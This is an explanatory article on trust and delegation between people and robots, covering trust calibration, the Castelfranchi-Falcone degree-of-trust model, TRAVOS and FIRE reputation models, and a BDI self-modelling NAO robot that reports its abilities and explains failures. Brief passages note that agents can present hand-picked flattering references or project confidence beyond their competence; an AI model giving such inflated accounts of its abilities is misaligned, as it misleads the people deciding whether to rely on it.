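# Trust and task delegation between people and robots that model, report and explain their own abilities

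## What it means to delegate a task to a robot

Delegation means handing a task, or part of one, to another agent instead of doing it oneself. The person delegating has to judge whether the other agent can do the job. This is hard with a robot because most people know little about what it can do or when it fails. One line of robotics research therefore has the robot do part of the judging. The robot keeps a model of its own abilities and knowledge, uses it to estimate how a task will go, and tells the person the estimate. It also asks for help when it lacks something it needs, and explains what went wrong.

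### A box on the wrong side of the room

A person at a desk who wants a box from the far side of the room can fetch it or ask a NAO, a small humanoid robot, to do it. *Endowing Robots with Self-Modeling Abilities for Trustful Human-Robot Interactions* (Castelfranchi, Chella and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar job as its test case and splits it into sub-goals: find the box, grasp it, and reach the right position. Each step can go wrong. The camera may miss the marker on the box, the box may be too big for the robot's hands, or the battery may run out on the way.

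The person is the trustor, who decides whether to rely on another for a task, and the robot is the trustee, which would carry it out. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that only an agent with goals and beliefs can be a trustor, because trust always concerns something the agent wants, but that a trustee need not have a mind. Reliance is the trustor's dependence on what the trustee does. For example, once a person has given a robot the job of delivering a box, the box arrives only if the robot brings it.

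Delegating a task differs from asking for advice, which Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) call consultation in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. In consultation, the person takes information or suggestions from the system and keeps the final decision. A person consults the NAO by asking which route is clear before carrying the box themselves, and delegates by letting the NAO carry it.

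Delegation can also give the robot more or less freedom. The box case uses what Castelfranchi and colleagues call literal help, in which the trustor hands over a sub-goal and the plan for reaching it, and the trustee adopts exactly those. With more freedom, the robot might pick its own route, or empty the box first and make two trips, so the person would have to trust its choices as well as its ability to grip the box.

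### An evaluation, a decision and an act

Castelfranchi and Falcone use the word "trust" for three things that people don't usually distinguish in everyday speech: the person's evaluation that the NAO can probably manage this box, the decision to rely on the robot, and the act of relying on it, when the person gives the order and goes back to work. In their 2000 paper, they describe trust as the "mental counter-part of delegation", meaning the beliefs and goals behind handing over the task.

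Castelfranchi and Falcone compute a degree of trust from the strength of the trustor's beliefs about the trustee's ability, opportunity and likely conduct. The trustor must then make a yes-or-no decision about whether to delegate. A person may give a robot a nine in ten chance of carrying a box safely and still carry it themselves because it contains a borrowed microscope. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow for this by including a limit on acceptable damage, since some losses are too large to risk however unlikely they are.

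People also rely on robots that they rate poorly. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2015 experiment with a visibly faulty home robot. Participants rated the robot less reliable and less trustworthy but still complied with its requests, including some that were irreversible or touched on privacy. Trust measured by questionnaire can therefore be lower than trust inferred from behaviour.

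In the best-known definition of trust in automation, from John Lee and Katrina See, trust is an attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) repeats this definition. Because an attitude is an evaluation, an experiment can raise trust without showing that anyone delegates more, or delegates better.

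### When trust matches ability

As an invented example, suppose that over many trials the NAO delivers small boxes nine times in ten and large boxes four times in ten. A person's trust is calibrated if their expectations are close to those rates. A person over-trusts the robot if they expect it to deliver large boxes nine times in ten too, and they may then give it a large box that it drops. A person might come to under-trust the robot after it drops one box, and then carry everything themselves, including the small boxes it handles well.

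Over-trusting a robot that moves among people can lead to unexpected contact, as Pagliarani and colleagues point out, while under-trusting it leaves a useful ability unused. Under-trust also tends to last, since a person who never gives the robot a box to carry never sees it succeed. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that a person who trusts too little waits for too much proof, specifies the task in too much detail, or checks so often that the checking interferes with the work. Delegating saves no effort if the person then walks beside the robot, ready to catch the box.

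The aim should therefore be appropriate reliance, not more trust. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) state this aim in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the research community on autonomous agents, and contrast it with maximum acceptance. Pagliarani and colleagues similarly distinguish trust, which belongs to the person, from trustworthiness, which belongs to the robot in a particular setting. A friendly face can increase a person's trust in a robot without making the robot more trustworthy.

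Even a correct estimate of the robot's average success rate is not enough. If large and small boxes come up equally often, a person who expects success 65% of the time, whatever the box, is right overall but wrong about every box. This person's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the degree to which trust distinguishes between levels of ability. They also call for specificity, which means trusting the right function at the right moment. In an example from Pagliarani and colleagues, a user sees a robot grasp things reliably and assumes that it will also hand them over safely.

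### Why one good performance misleads

Most people would form their expectations of the NAO by watching it. This works well between people. Anyone who sees a colleague carry a box across a room can assume that the colleague could also carry a slightly bigger one, walk round a chair, and stop if a child ran past, because in people these abilities usually come together.

A machine that does one task well often does related tasks badly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *What Will Transformers Transform?* (2023), repeated his 2017 warning that people infer wider competence from how well something performs a task, and that this inference fails for an AI program, whose competence "may be extraordinarily narrow". Narrowness is a weaker point now that AI systems cover a far wider range of tasks than they did in 2017, but uneven ability is still enough to mislead an observer. A robot that carries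 objects well but hands them over badly will do so however many other tasks it can perform.

In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) pair this problem with a second one, which is that autonomous systems generally have no awareness of their own competence and no way to communicate it, although people expect both from those they deal with. An ordinary robot would just try to lift the large box, where a human colleague would look at it and say it was too much for one person.

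Experiments confirm that people carry trust from one task to another, more so when the tasks are similar. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), participants watched a robot succeed or fail at one task and then rated their trust in it for others. For household tasks, the average gap in trust between the observed task and another of the same category was 0.28 on the study's scale, compared with 1.78 for tasks of a different category. What participants saw also changed their trust in dissimilar tasks, but less. However, people judge similarity by human standards. Two cartons of the same size look like the same job to a person, but if one has a glossy surface that hides its marker from the camera, they are very different jobs for the robot.

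Biswas and colleagues measured the carry-over more exactly, using software instead of a robot. They gave 240 people a simulated AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers had fixed separately for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. A participant whose belief about the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. Whether they delegated depended mainly on their beliefs about accuracy. If people treat robots the same way, someone who has seen a robot carry small boxes will rely partly on that experience when deciding whether to let it carry a large one, and will revise their belief only slowly if it drops a few.

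Some of the misjudgement starts before the robot moves. Brooks writes in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Robotics* that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do". The NAO has arms and hands, and people expect things with arms and hands to be able to carry objects.

### The 2019 proposal

Castelfranchi, Chella, Falcone, Lanza and Seidita proposed that the robot should give the observer the missing information needed to judge how far to trust it. They contrast this with earlier models of trust between software agents, in which the trustor makes the assessment. One such model calculates trust from past dealings, and uses information from third parties when there are few of these. In the 2019 proposal, the robot can recognise that it lacks the knowledge for a task and ask for help. They call this "some kind of reverse logic". The person still judges how far to trust the robot,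 but no longer has to work this out alone, because "it is the trustee who provides the means to do so".

To provide that material, the robot needs a self-model, a stored representation of its abilities, its knowledge and the conditions its actions require. From the self-model it can produce a self-assessment, an estimate of how well it will do, is doing or did on a particular task. For example, the self-model includes how wide the robot's hands open, while a self-assessment might be that this box has a 40% chance of arriving.

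Castelfranchi and colleagues built their version as a BDI agent, a program that chooses its actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, all of which are stored as data. A belief is a statement the program currently treats as true, such as the battery level or the position of the box. A desire is a goal it could pursue, and an intention is a goal or plan it has committed to. The program repeatedly reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, settles on a goal, picks a plan that should reach the goal, carries out a step, and checks whether the plan still makes sense. This design is useful for explanation because the program's reasons stay on record. If each action comes with the beliefs it needs, a program that stops can look up which belief stopped it, such as a battery level below the limit, and report it.

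The 2019 paper presents a design and a demonstration. Its central claim about trust is a hypothesis, and the researchers reported no measurements of trust. The NAO robot could justify its failures, but the researchers left asking for help and making a new plan to future work. They also set the robot's goal in code to stand in for a person's command, so nobody in the demonstration had to choose whether to delegate.

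A person who accepts the robot's account of its abilities now has to trust it to report them accurately as well as to carry the box. Mirsky and colleagues warn that agents which use natural language can produce confidence and warmth independently of demonstrated competence. Castelfranchi and Falcone had already included the trustee's belief that it can do the job in their account of trust, remarking that "It is difficult to trust someone who does not trust himself!" A robot that truthfully reports a four in ten chance of succeeding with the large box will probably not be given the job. That is a good result by the standard of calibrated trust, but it would count as a failure in a study that measured only how often people used the robot.

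Later work by the same group applies the idea to the robot's understanding of the user. In *Robot's Self-Trust as Precondition for being a Good Collaborator*, Cantucci, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2021) designed a simulated experiment in which a robot learns how far to trust that understanding. They wanted to show that such a robot can keep the user satisfied even as its understanding gets worse.

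### Before, during and after the task

A robot can usefully tell a person different things before, during and after a task. Frasca, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Do This?*, call these three kinds of self-assessment *a priori*, *in situ* and *a posteriori*. They illustrate them with an imagined search for wounded people after a disaster. Before the search, a person asks the robot whether it can enter a building, and it answers that it has found an open path. Once inside, it reports that a door will not open and that it doubts it can break the door down, so the person tells it to look for a hole in the wall. Afterwards it explains how it got in, and the person tells it to remember the method. Frasca and colleagues wrote that such exchanges were "not quite attainable yet", and demonstrated a simpler version on a NAO robot.

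In the box case, the robot can give a confidence report before it starts, which is a self-assessment in words, as a number or on a display. This helps the person decide whether to delegate at all. During the task, the robot may meet a knowledge gap, something it needs to know but does not, such as which of two tables the person meant. It can then make a help request, asking for information, a correction or a takeover, and the person has to decide whether to step in. Afterwards, it can offer a justification, which explains why an action succeeded or failed by drawing on the beliefs tied to that action. The justification does not undo a failure such as dropping the box, but it helps the person decide whether to send the robot next time, and the robot can revise its own estimates.

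The timing is less strict in practice. A robot that refuses the large box should explain why before anything has happened, and it can ask about the two tables before it sets off. Still, a problem tends to cause less trouble the earlier the person learns of it. If the robot warns them beforehand, they only have to walk across the room. A request halfway through interrupts them, and an explanation at the end comes after the damage.

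The research problems follow the order of the job. The person has to decide whether to delegate, and whether to rely on their own impression, what others say or the robot's own report. To give a reliable report, the robot needs a self-model and a way to estimate its chance of success from that model, both before it starts and while it works. It then has to present the estimate in a form that helps the person decide. When it finds a gap in its knowledge, it has to weigh how useful an answer would be against the disruption of asking someone. Its requests also affect how people see it and how much work they have left. The robot also has to explain its actions, refusals and failures. Since a robot can report a 90% chance of success and then drop half the boxes it handles, someone has to check its reports against its performance.

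## Deciding whether to delegate, and whose assessment to use

A person deciding whether to have the robot carry the box needs to specify much more than "I trust the robot." Castelfranchi and colleagues write trust as a relation with five places, TRUST(X Y C τ g). X is the trustor (the person at the desk), Y is the trustee (the NAO), and C is the context in which the trustee acts (the room with its chairs and lighting). The task, τ (tau), consists of an act, here carrying the box, and its result. The trustor's goal, g, must be part of that result. The result may include a drained battery as well as a delivered box, but the goal is only that the box arrives.

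A change in any of the five can make trust more or less justified. Leaving a chair in the way changes the context, and filling the box with books changes the task, even though the robot is the same in both cases.

### What the person has to believe

Castelfranchi and Falcone list seven beliefs behind a decision to delegate. The person believes that the NAO can carry the box (competence) and that it actually will (disposition). The person also believes that they need the robot, or are at least better off relying on it (dependence), and that the box will arrive as a result (fulfilment). The other three beliefs are about the robot's mind. The person believes that it has decided to do the task (willingness), that it will not change its mind halfway (persistence), and that it knows it can do the task (self-confidence).

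A BDI agent like the one on the NAO is willing to make the delivery if its program has adopted it as an intention. It is persistent if no other goal, such as recharging, will take priority over the delivery. It is self-confident if its stored beliefs about its own abilities include being able to deliver a box like this one.

To get from beliefs to a decision, Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate a degree of trust:

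degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the trustor holds the corresponding belief. Opportunity covers the conditions and resources for the task, such as a clear floor and a charged battery. Willingness is itself the product of two such numbers, one for the belief that the trustee intends to act and one for the belief that it will persist. Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them makes the product low. For example, trust in a robot with a perfect grip is low if the trustor believes it can't cross the room. *Principles of trust for MAS* (Falcone, 1998), a paper on systems of many software agents, had already proposed a degree of trust as the basis for a rational decision to delegate.

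This formula has no separate factor for self-confidence. If the NAO announces that it can carry the box, this raises the degree of trust only by changing the person's beliefs about its ability, opportunity or willingness.

The factors also combine how probable the trustor thinks something is with how far the trustor trusts that belief, because Castelfranchi and Falcone use "credibility", their name for the strength of a belief, to mean both. Someone who has never seen a NAO lift anything and someone who has watched it drop every second box might both put its ability at 0.5. The formula would treat them alike, though the first person has much more to gain from asking the robot about its ability.

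### When delegation pays

This example uses invented numbers to show how the degree of trust leads to a decision. A delivered box is worth 10 to the person and a dropped one is worth −20. If they carry the box themselves, they are sure to succeed, but the time and effort subtract 4, leaving 6. If the robot's chance of success is p, delegating is worth 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, on average. This is more than 6 only if p is above 26/30, about 0.87.

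The person puts opportunity at 0.95, ability at 0.90 and willingness at 0.98. The product is 0.84, which makes delegating worth about 5.1, so the person should fetch the box themselves. The robot then tells the person that the box is within its carrying limits. This raises the person's estimate of its ability to 0.97, although its actual ability hasn't changed. The product is now 0.90 and delegating is worth about 7.1, so the person should delegate.

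The threshold depends on the person and the occasion. Someone with a bad back, for whom the effort of carrying the box counts as 10 instead of 4, gains nothing by doing it themselves, so they should delegate whenever the chance of success is above 0.67. The dependence belief affects the decision here through the value of the alternatives to delegating.

Unlike this threshold, the limit on acceptable damage ignores probability. Suppose the box holds the borrowed microscope and dropping it would cost 500. The threshold rises to 506/510, just over 0.99, and a robot with a 0.995 chance of success would still meet it. A person whose limit is 100 would refuse anyway, however large the benefit. Many people seem to decide like this about things they can't replace. Taken literally, the rule is too strict, because the person could also trip while carrying the microscope, so the limit would forbid them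 to move it at all.

### Failures that come together

Multiplying the factors is only correct if they are independent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone state as an assumption. The assumption is weak for robots because a single cause can lower all three factors. A heavy box, for example, strains the grip and drains the battery sooner, which makes the program more likely to abandon the delivery to recharge. Castelfranchi and Falcone describe such links themselves elsewhere in the paper, observing that trusting someone's ability includes trusting them to notice and deal with outside problems.

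Who should carry the box can depend on this assumption. If the first set of numbers are success rates, poor conditions ruin 5% of deliveries, lack of ability ruins 10%, and an abandoned plan ruins 2%. If no delivery has more than one of these problems, the robot fails 17% of the time, a success rate of 0.83. If the two rarer problems affect only deliveries that the robot would have dropped anyway, it fails 10% of the time, a success rate of 0.90. The product, 0.84, and the threshold, 0.87, both fall within that range. Once ability rises to 0.97, the range is 0.90 to 0.95, so delegating is right however the failures overlap.

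A person who knew how the factors were connected could avoid the problem by asking three questions in order: how likely the conditions are to be good, how likely the robot is to manage the box in those conditions, and how likely it is to keep going if it can manage. The person could multiply the answers without assuming that the factors are independent, but would need to know how a heavy box affects the battery. The robot's self-model could record this, whereas most users would have to guess.

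### Is trust more than a probability?

If the decision only requires comparing 0.84 with 0.87, the word "trust" may not add anything. The sociologist Diego Gambetta defined trust as a subjective probability that another agent will do something one's own welfare depends on. The economist Oliver Williamson went further and argued that talk of trust in commerce is redundant, since calculated risk already covers it. He wanted to keep the word for family, friends and lovers.

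Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that Williamson would be right if trust were only a probability, but they argue that it isn't. One of their arguments concerns where the probability comes from. An anxious father who wants to know whether a young man is safe company for his daughter asks his son about the man's character and upbringing. He doesn't ask for the probability of an assault, and he has no interest in the colour of the man's car. A bare probability doesn't explain why the man's character is relevant and the colour of his car is not.

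Their other main argument rests on the difference between internal and external causes of success. Ability and willingness are internal to the trustee, while opportunity is external. A second robot with an opportunity of 0.90 and an ability of 0.95, the reverse of the NAO's values, would have the same degree of trust, 0.84, but need a different remedy. Clearing the floor would help the second robot most, while the NAO needs a lighter box or a better grip. Someone who knows only the degree of trust can't tell which to do. A higher value for one kind of cause can also make up for a lower value for the other. With opportunity at 1, the NAO would need an ability of just under 0.89 to reach the threshold, but with opportunity at 0.90 it would need 0.98.

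Castelfranchi and Falcone go further and say that two people, or one person in two situations, may decide differently at the same overall probability, depending on whether the doubt is about the trustee or the circumstances.

The probability view can be defended well against much of this criticism. A probabilistic model can link box weight, grip, battery and delivery, showing which facts are relevant and what each remedy would do. If people refuse an unreliable robot but accept an equally risky room, perhaps they mind the two kinds of failure differently, and that difference belongs in the values assigned to the outcomes. Castelfranchi and Falcone's own formula also produces a single number. The criticism still supports a narrower but useful claim, that nobody can explain, correct or improve an estimate of trust after discarding the parts that went into it.

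Other researchers, working in formal logic, have taken the same side. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues object that a numerical representation loses important properties of trust and reputation, and *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, by Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, includes a concept of comparative trust. Ranking one robot above another may be enough when a person has several to choose from, but someone with a single NAO robot still has to decide whether it is likely enough to succeed.

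*Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks* (Xie, Bodala and colleagues, 2019) bears on the dispute because it reports an experiment that recorded decisions as well as ratings. In an online game, 400 people chose whether to let a simulated drone pick its own destination or give up points to steer it themselves. The drones differed in capability and risk tolerance. The researchers told half the participants that another person was flying the drone, and analysed what influenced decisions to delegate among the 200 who thought they were dealing with a robot.

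A model that combined participants' overall trust ratings with their judgments of the drone's capability and intention predicted their decisions to delegate better than the trust ratings alone. Intention mattered mainly because of how well it matched the participant's own attitude to risk. People who liked risk delegated more to a drone they thought took risks, and cautious people delegated less to such a drone.

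This is good evidence against relying on one trust rating. It is weaker evidence against Gambetta, because a drone that chooses long shots is a different gamble from a cautious one, so an economist would expect people to treat the two differently. Participants who thought they were working with a person also reported more trust than those paired with a robot, but they did not delegate significantly more often.

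### Counting past successes

The calculations so far use numbers that the person must first obtain. In trustor-side assessment, the trustor works them out from personal experience, others' reports, or inference from what they can observe.

TRAVOS is a model of the first two, which Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, designed for software agents that belong to different organisations and may let each other down. It adopts Gambetta's definition, so trust is the estimated probability that the trustee will do what it agreed to do. Before any dealings, TRAVOS treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each one it updates this distribution by Bayes' rule, and the trust value is the average of the result. This comes to a simple formula:

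trust = (successes + 1) / (successes + failures + 2)

A NAO that has delivered eight boxes and dropped two gets 9/12, or 0.75. This is a little below its raw success rate of 0.80 because the formula pulls small samples towards one half. After 80 successes and 20 failures, the value would be 0.79.

TRAVOS also measures how reliable its estimate is, which the degree of trust cannot do. It calculates a confidence value, the probability that the true success rate lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. With a margin of 0.1, confidence is about 0.58 after ten boxes and 0.99 after a hundred. If confidence is below a set minimum, the trustor asks others for their records and adds up the counts. Adding the record of a colleague who has seen 18 deliveries and 2 drops would give 26 deliveries and 4 drops in total, and trust would be 27/32, or 0.84.

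Adding the counts makes sense only if the trustee behaves the same way for everyone, the others report truthfully, and everyone means the same thing by success. Teacy and colleagues expect the first two conditions to fail often, so TRAVOS discounts sources whose past opinions were inaccurate. A truthful colleague can still mislead, for example if their office has a smoother floor or they only ask the robot to carry paper.

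The person's own record can mislead in the same way. Suppose that both failures were heavy boxes and all eight successes were light ones. Using the costs from the earlier example, the same ten trials then support different decisions:

| Record used | Delivered | Dropped | Estimated chance | Value of delegating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All boxes | 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 2.5 | Carry it oneself |
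| Light boxes | 8 | 0 | 0.90 | 7 | Delegate |
| Heavy boxes | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | −12.5 | Carry it oneself |

A person who relies on the average never delegates, so they lose the robot's help with every light box. If the stakes were somewhat lower, they would make the opposite mistake and delegate the heavy boxes too.

Teacy and colleagues recognise this problem. They assume that all the dealings in a record involve similar obligations, and advise assessing a trustee separately where the obligations differ. The trustor must then work out which differences matter. The two dropped boxes were heavy, but they may also have been the only glossy ones, or the last ones of the day, when the battery was low. Splitting the record also leaves less evidence for each assessment. With two heavy boxes to go on, TRAVOS would give its estimate of 0.25 a confidence of only 0.34.

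### References and flattering evidence

*FIRE* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004) combines four sources of information so that a newcomer can assess a trustee it has no experience with. The first is the trustor's own past ratings, with recent ratings counting for more. The second is rules about roles; for example, a buyer might expect a government seller to deliver what it promised. The third is reports from witnesses. The fourth, which Huynh and colleagues introduced, is references that the trustee collects from past partners and presents to the trustor, as a job applicant does.

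FIRE takes a weighted average of the four. The weight of each source depends on how important the user considers it and how reliable its ratings are. Ratings count as more reliable when there are many of them and they agree.

References are usually available even when the other sources are not, but a trustee can choose which ones to show. Huynh and colleagues therefore warn that references may overestimate performance. FIRE's ratings run from −1 to +1, so eight perfect deliveries and two complete failures average 0.6. Suppose the user considers direct experience and references equally important, and ten ratings enough for full weight. If the robot then adds five perfect references, the combined value rises to 0.77. FIRE counts agreement among ratings as reliability, so the hand-picked references lose no weight for being uniform.

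In a simulation with 100 service providers, agents using FIRE gained about 40% more from their dealings than agents using an older model that treated all ratings alike. However, every agent in the simulation reported honestly, so the result gives little evidence of how well FIRE works when agents lie.

FIRE also keeps separate ratings for separate qualities, such as price and speed of delivery. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, explain that one overall value is too abstract for many decisions about delegation. They compare a news service that is always correct but sometimes late with one that is always first but less accurate. Which is better depends on what the user needs. Similarly, someone waiting for a microscope would want a robot that never drops anything, even if it is slow, while someone waiting for lunch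 might prefer a faster, less careful one.

### Visible signs and hidden traits

People rarely decide whom to trust by counting past successes and failures. They trust a bus driver they have never met because of the uniform and the bus. In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues model this reasoning with two terms from Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta. Manifesta are the signs an observer can see, and krypta are the hidden traits that determine how well someone performs. The trustor uses the signs to place a stranger in a category, such as surgeon or dentist, and assumes the stranger has the traits typical of that category.

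Falcone and colleagues compared strategies in a simulation where trustors delegated medical tasks to 100 simulated practitioners over 200 rounds. A score of 1 meant always choosing the best practitioner available. For a dental operation, choosing at random scored 0.52, averaging past results scored 0.76, using categories with no memory of past results scored 0.86, and combining categories with experience scored 0.98. Averaging found the best practitioner only after about 100 rounds of trying everyone. When outside conditions could shift results by up to 20%, the combined strategy fell to 0.86, while a strategy that also took the conditions into account scored 0.93. This supports separating external causes from internal ones.

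The simulation assumes that signs are never deceptive. This is reasonable for dentists, whose training and licences tie the title to the skill, but a robot's hands aren't reliable evidence of what it can do. Two NAOs can look identical but run different software, and one program may never have been used to grip anything heavy. Categories also helped less when the task didn't point to a particular speciality. For treating an infection, using categories scored 0.92, against 0.84 for averaging and 0.68 for random choice. A request such as "carry this over here" may be more like treating an infection than performing a dental operation in this respect.

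### How trust moves between tasks

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* found that how far trust carries over to a new task depends on whether that task is easier or harder, as well as on how similar it is. After participants watched a simulated car succeed at a manoeuvre, their trust in it to perform an easier one differed from their trust in the one they had seen by 1.25 points on a seven-point scale. For a harder manoeuvre, the difference was 2.43 points. People who see a robot carry a heavy box will readily give it a light one, but people who have only seen it carry a light box are slower to give it a heavy one. After a failure, distrust seemed to carry over more to harder tasks than to easier ones, but the 32 participants were too few to establish this.

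Such caution is sensible if the same things are hard for the person and the robot. But participants disagreed about what would be hard for the robot. Some thought a lemon would be harder for it to pick up and put down than a glass cup.

The researchers also gave participants a general questionnaire about trust in the robot. Its scores had a correlation of 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in the robot on tasks like the ones participants had watched, but only 0.5 to 0.6 on tasks of another category. A general trust score is therefore a weak predictor of whether someone who has seen a robot navigate will let it pick things up.

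To predict such judgements, the researchers treat trust as a function that gives each task its own value between 0 and 1. One version uses a description of each task to place it in a space learned from the data, where tasks that people consider similar lie close together. When the robot succeeds at a task, trust rises for that task and, by a smaller amount, for nearby tasks. Trust starts lower for tasks that people expect to be difficult, so one success at an easy task does not raise it much for the difficult ones. The researchers' models predicted trust in new tasks better than earlier models that keep one value for the whole robot.

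Xie and colleagues also found, in their drone game, that judgements of capability carried over better to a task that needed the same skill, and judgements of intention to one with the same kind of risk. In the 2018 study, though, each participant saw just two demonstrations, both successes or both failures, so nobody could have noticed a pattern like the one with the heavy boxes.

### What the robot's own assessment adds

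In trustee-side assessment, the trustee evaluates itself and gives the trustor the result. A robot can report that a box is too wide for its hands without a record of earlier deliveries. It can also check things that the person can't see, such as its battery level and whether its camera has found the marker on the box. Of the three factors in the degree of trust, willingness is the hardest for an observer to judge, but a BDI agent can report it more easily than the other two because it stores its intentions.

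A report of this kind helps by separating cases that the person would otherwise average together. In the worked example, the person's initial belief of 0.90 in the robot's ability could be an average over two kinds of box. Four boxes in five are within the robot's limits, and it manages those 97% of the time and the rest 62% of the time. Without a report, the person carries every box and gains 6 each time. With a truthful report, they delegate the boxes that are within limits, carry the others, and gain about 6.9 on average. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise a trustor to stop gathering evidence when the loss from gathering more would exceed its value. On these numbers, asking the robot is worthwhile as long as it reduces the person's gain by less than 0.9. The person could learn the same thing by watching the robot drop a few heavy boxes, but they would lose 20 each time.

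The robot can also say which factor is causing the problem. A person who hears that the battery is too low knows that the problem is temporary and has nothing to do with the box. In TRAVOS, the same incident would count as another failure and lower the estimate for every later delivery.

A robot's self-assessment somewhat resembles the references in FIRE, since the trustee supplies the evidence in both cases. However, references are other agents' ratings of past work, which the trustee can select but did not write. A self-assessment is the robot's own estimate for the box in front of it. It is more specific than a reference, but no other agent vouches for it, so the person needs some other reason to believe it.

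Even an honest robot can't report a fault that none of its sensors detect, such as a worn finger pad, or a toy that someone leaves on the floor after the robot has planned its route. If the weight limit in its self-model is too high, every estimate based on that limit will be too high as well. A record of deliveries would eventually reveal all of these problems, because a dropped box counts as a failure whatever the cause.

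The two kinds of assessment are most useful together. If the robot reports that weight limits its performance, the person knows to sort past deliveries by weight and can ignore the colour of the boxes. The sorted record gives a success rate for heavy boxes that doesn't depend on the robot's self-assessment.

The robot also lacks some of the information needed to decide who should carry the box. It may correctly estimate its chance of success at 0.90 without having been told that the box contains a borrowed microscope, or that the person has a bad back. Unless someone tells it how bad a drop would be and what the alternative is, it has no basis for judging whether it should carry the box.

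## Building a robot that models its own abilities and knowledge

A NAO robot needs a self-model before it can report whether it is able to carry a box. The model could start with a list of the robot's dimensions and weight limit, but that list wouldn't help it explain why it stopped halfway across the room. To explain that, its program has to keep track of what each step of the job depends on and check whether those conditions hold.

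Castelfranchi and colleagues therefore based their 2019 self-model on links between actions and beliefs. They compare it with the knowledge a person uses to leave a room. The person has to stand up, walk to the door, open it with a key and go out, and each step depends on facts about the room or the person. Opening the door, for example, requires knowing that it takes a key and having that key. Someone who knows this but doesn't have the key can explain why they can't get out.

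The 2019 team came from the University of Palermo and Italy's National Research Council in Rome, and both groups have since developed the design further. The Palermo researchers have worked on how a robot learns new concepts and explains its actions, while the Rome researchers have studied how much freedom it should take with a request.

### Pairing each action with the beliefs it needs

In the five-place trust relation, the task τ consists of an act, α, and its result. The Palermo design breaks the act into small plans, and each plan pairs one action with the beliefs it needs:

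α = π₁ ∪ π₂ ∪ … ∪ πₙ, where πᵢ = γᵢ ∘ Bᵢ

Here π (pi) is a plan, γ (gamma) is an action, and B is the part of the robot's stored beliefs needed for the action. The circle only pairs the action with those beliefs.

In the box case, the last sub-goal is to reach the right position, which involves walking and holding the box. Castelfranchi and colleagues pair walking with beliefs about the battery's current level and lowest acceptable level. They pair holding the box with information from the camera and a belief about whether the robot has dropped the box.

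Ordinary BDI programs also attach conditions to their plans, and Castelfranchi and colleagues point out that their model doesn't change how programmers write the agent. The model adds a record of which knowledge is linked to which action, so the program doesn't have to search everything it has stored when an action fails.

Chella (2019), in *Self-Consciousness and Theory of Mind for a Robot Developing Trust Relationships*, the final report on a project funded by the US Air Force, explains how designers build this record in four steps:

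1. They split the main goal into sub-goals.
2. They describe the environment. The box is a concept, being dropped is a property it can have, and holding is an action the robot can perform on it.
3. They work out plans for each sub-goal and assign them to the robot if it has the necessary capabilities.
4. They draw an "assignment tree", which links every action to the capabilities and beliefs it requires.

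The description of the environment includes the robot itself, so the program represents a low battery in the same way as a heavy box. People complete all four steps before the robot starts work, so the self-model is at first the designers' account of the robot and contains their mistakes.

### Checking an action and giving a reason

The design uses two existing tools. Jason, a programming language for BDI agents, holds the robot's beliefs, goals and plans and selects what to do next. Each Jason plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. CArtAgO, a framework for building environments in which agents can act, connects Jason to the world. The NAO's perception software turns sensor readings into beliefs, and CArtAgO operations carry out actions. When Jason selects walking, for example, a CArtAgO operation makes the robot walk.

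Castelfranchi and colleagues add a function to the BDI cycle at the point where the program has a plan and is about to choose an action:

Ac ← action(B, Cap)

This gathers the beliefs needed for the action (B) and the robot's capabilities for it (Cap). A robot can have the right knowledge without the capability. In one of Chella's examples, a robot knows how to do something but its arms are too short.

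The program then goes through the actions one by one. It evaluates each action and produces a justification from the action and its beliefs:

J ← justify(α, B)

A standard BDI program already checks whether it has achieved its goal and whether the goal has become impossible. The new step connects that check to particular beliefs, so the program can give a possible reason when it fails. The 2019 paper doesn't give a general method for evaluating or justifying an action, and its demonstration uses rules written by the programmers for both.

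### The battery and the dropped box

One pair of rules applies when the robot is about to walk. If the battery level is below the limit, the robot announces that its battery is exhausted and asks to charge. If the level is at or above the limit, the robot walks. Another pair applies to holding the box. If the robot has no record of dropping the box, it carries on, and if it has dropped the box, it announces this. (The printed program marks these rules with plus and minus signs, but a plus stands for refusal in the battery rules and for success in the box rules.)

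The battery message is more useful than "The box is dropped" because it includes a remedy. The message about the box only repeats the robot's belief, and the person has probably already heard the box fall. The robot can't add that the box was too heavy, because no rule connects dropping to weight. The designers could add one, but the robot would then need another rule to explain why it tried to lift a heavy box.

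The robot can stay silent even in conditions that its designers foresaw. Both box rules require a belief about the camera's readings, although neither tests the belief's value. In Jason, a rule doesn't apply if a belief in its condition is missing. If the camera supplied nothing, the robot would therefore give neither message unless the programmers had written another rule for that case. Jason tests a rule's condition when it selects the rule. The printed rules compare the battery with its limit before the robot sets off, so they wouldn't detect a battery that ran low halfway across the room.

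A robot may also report something true that is not the reason it failed. Suppose a faulty motor stops the robot while its battery is also low. The robot will give the low battery as the reason, and the person will charge it and send it off again with the same faulty motor. The program can only choose among the explanations its designers prepared.

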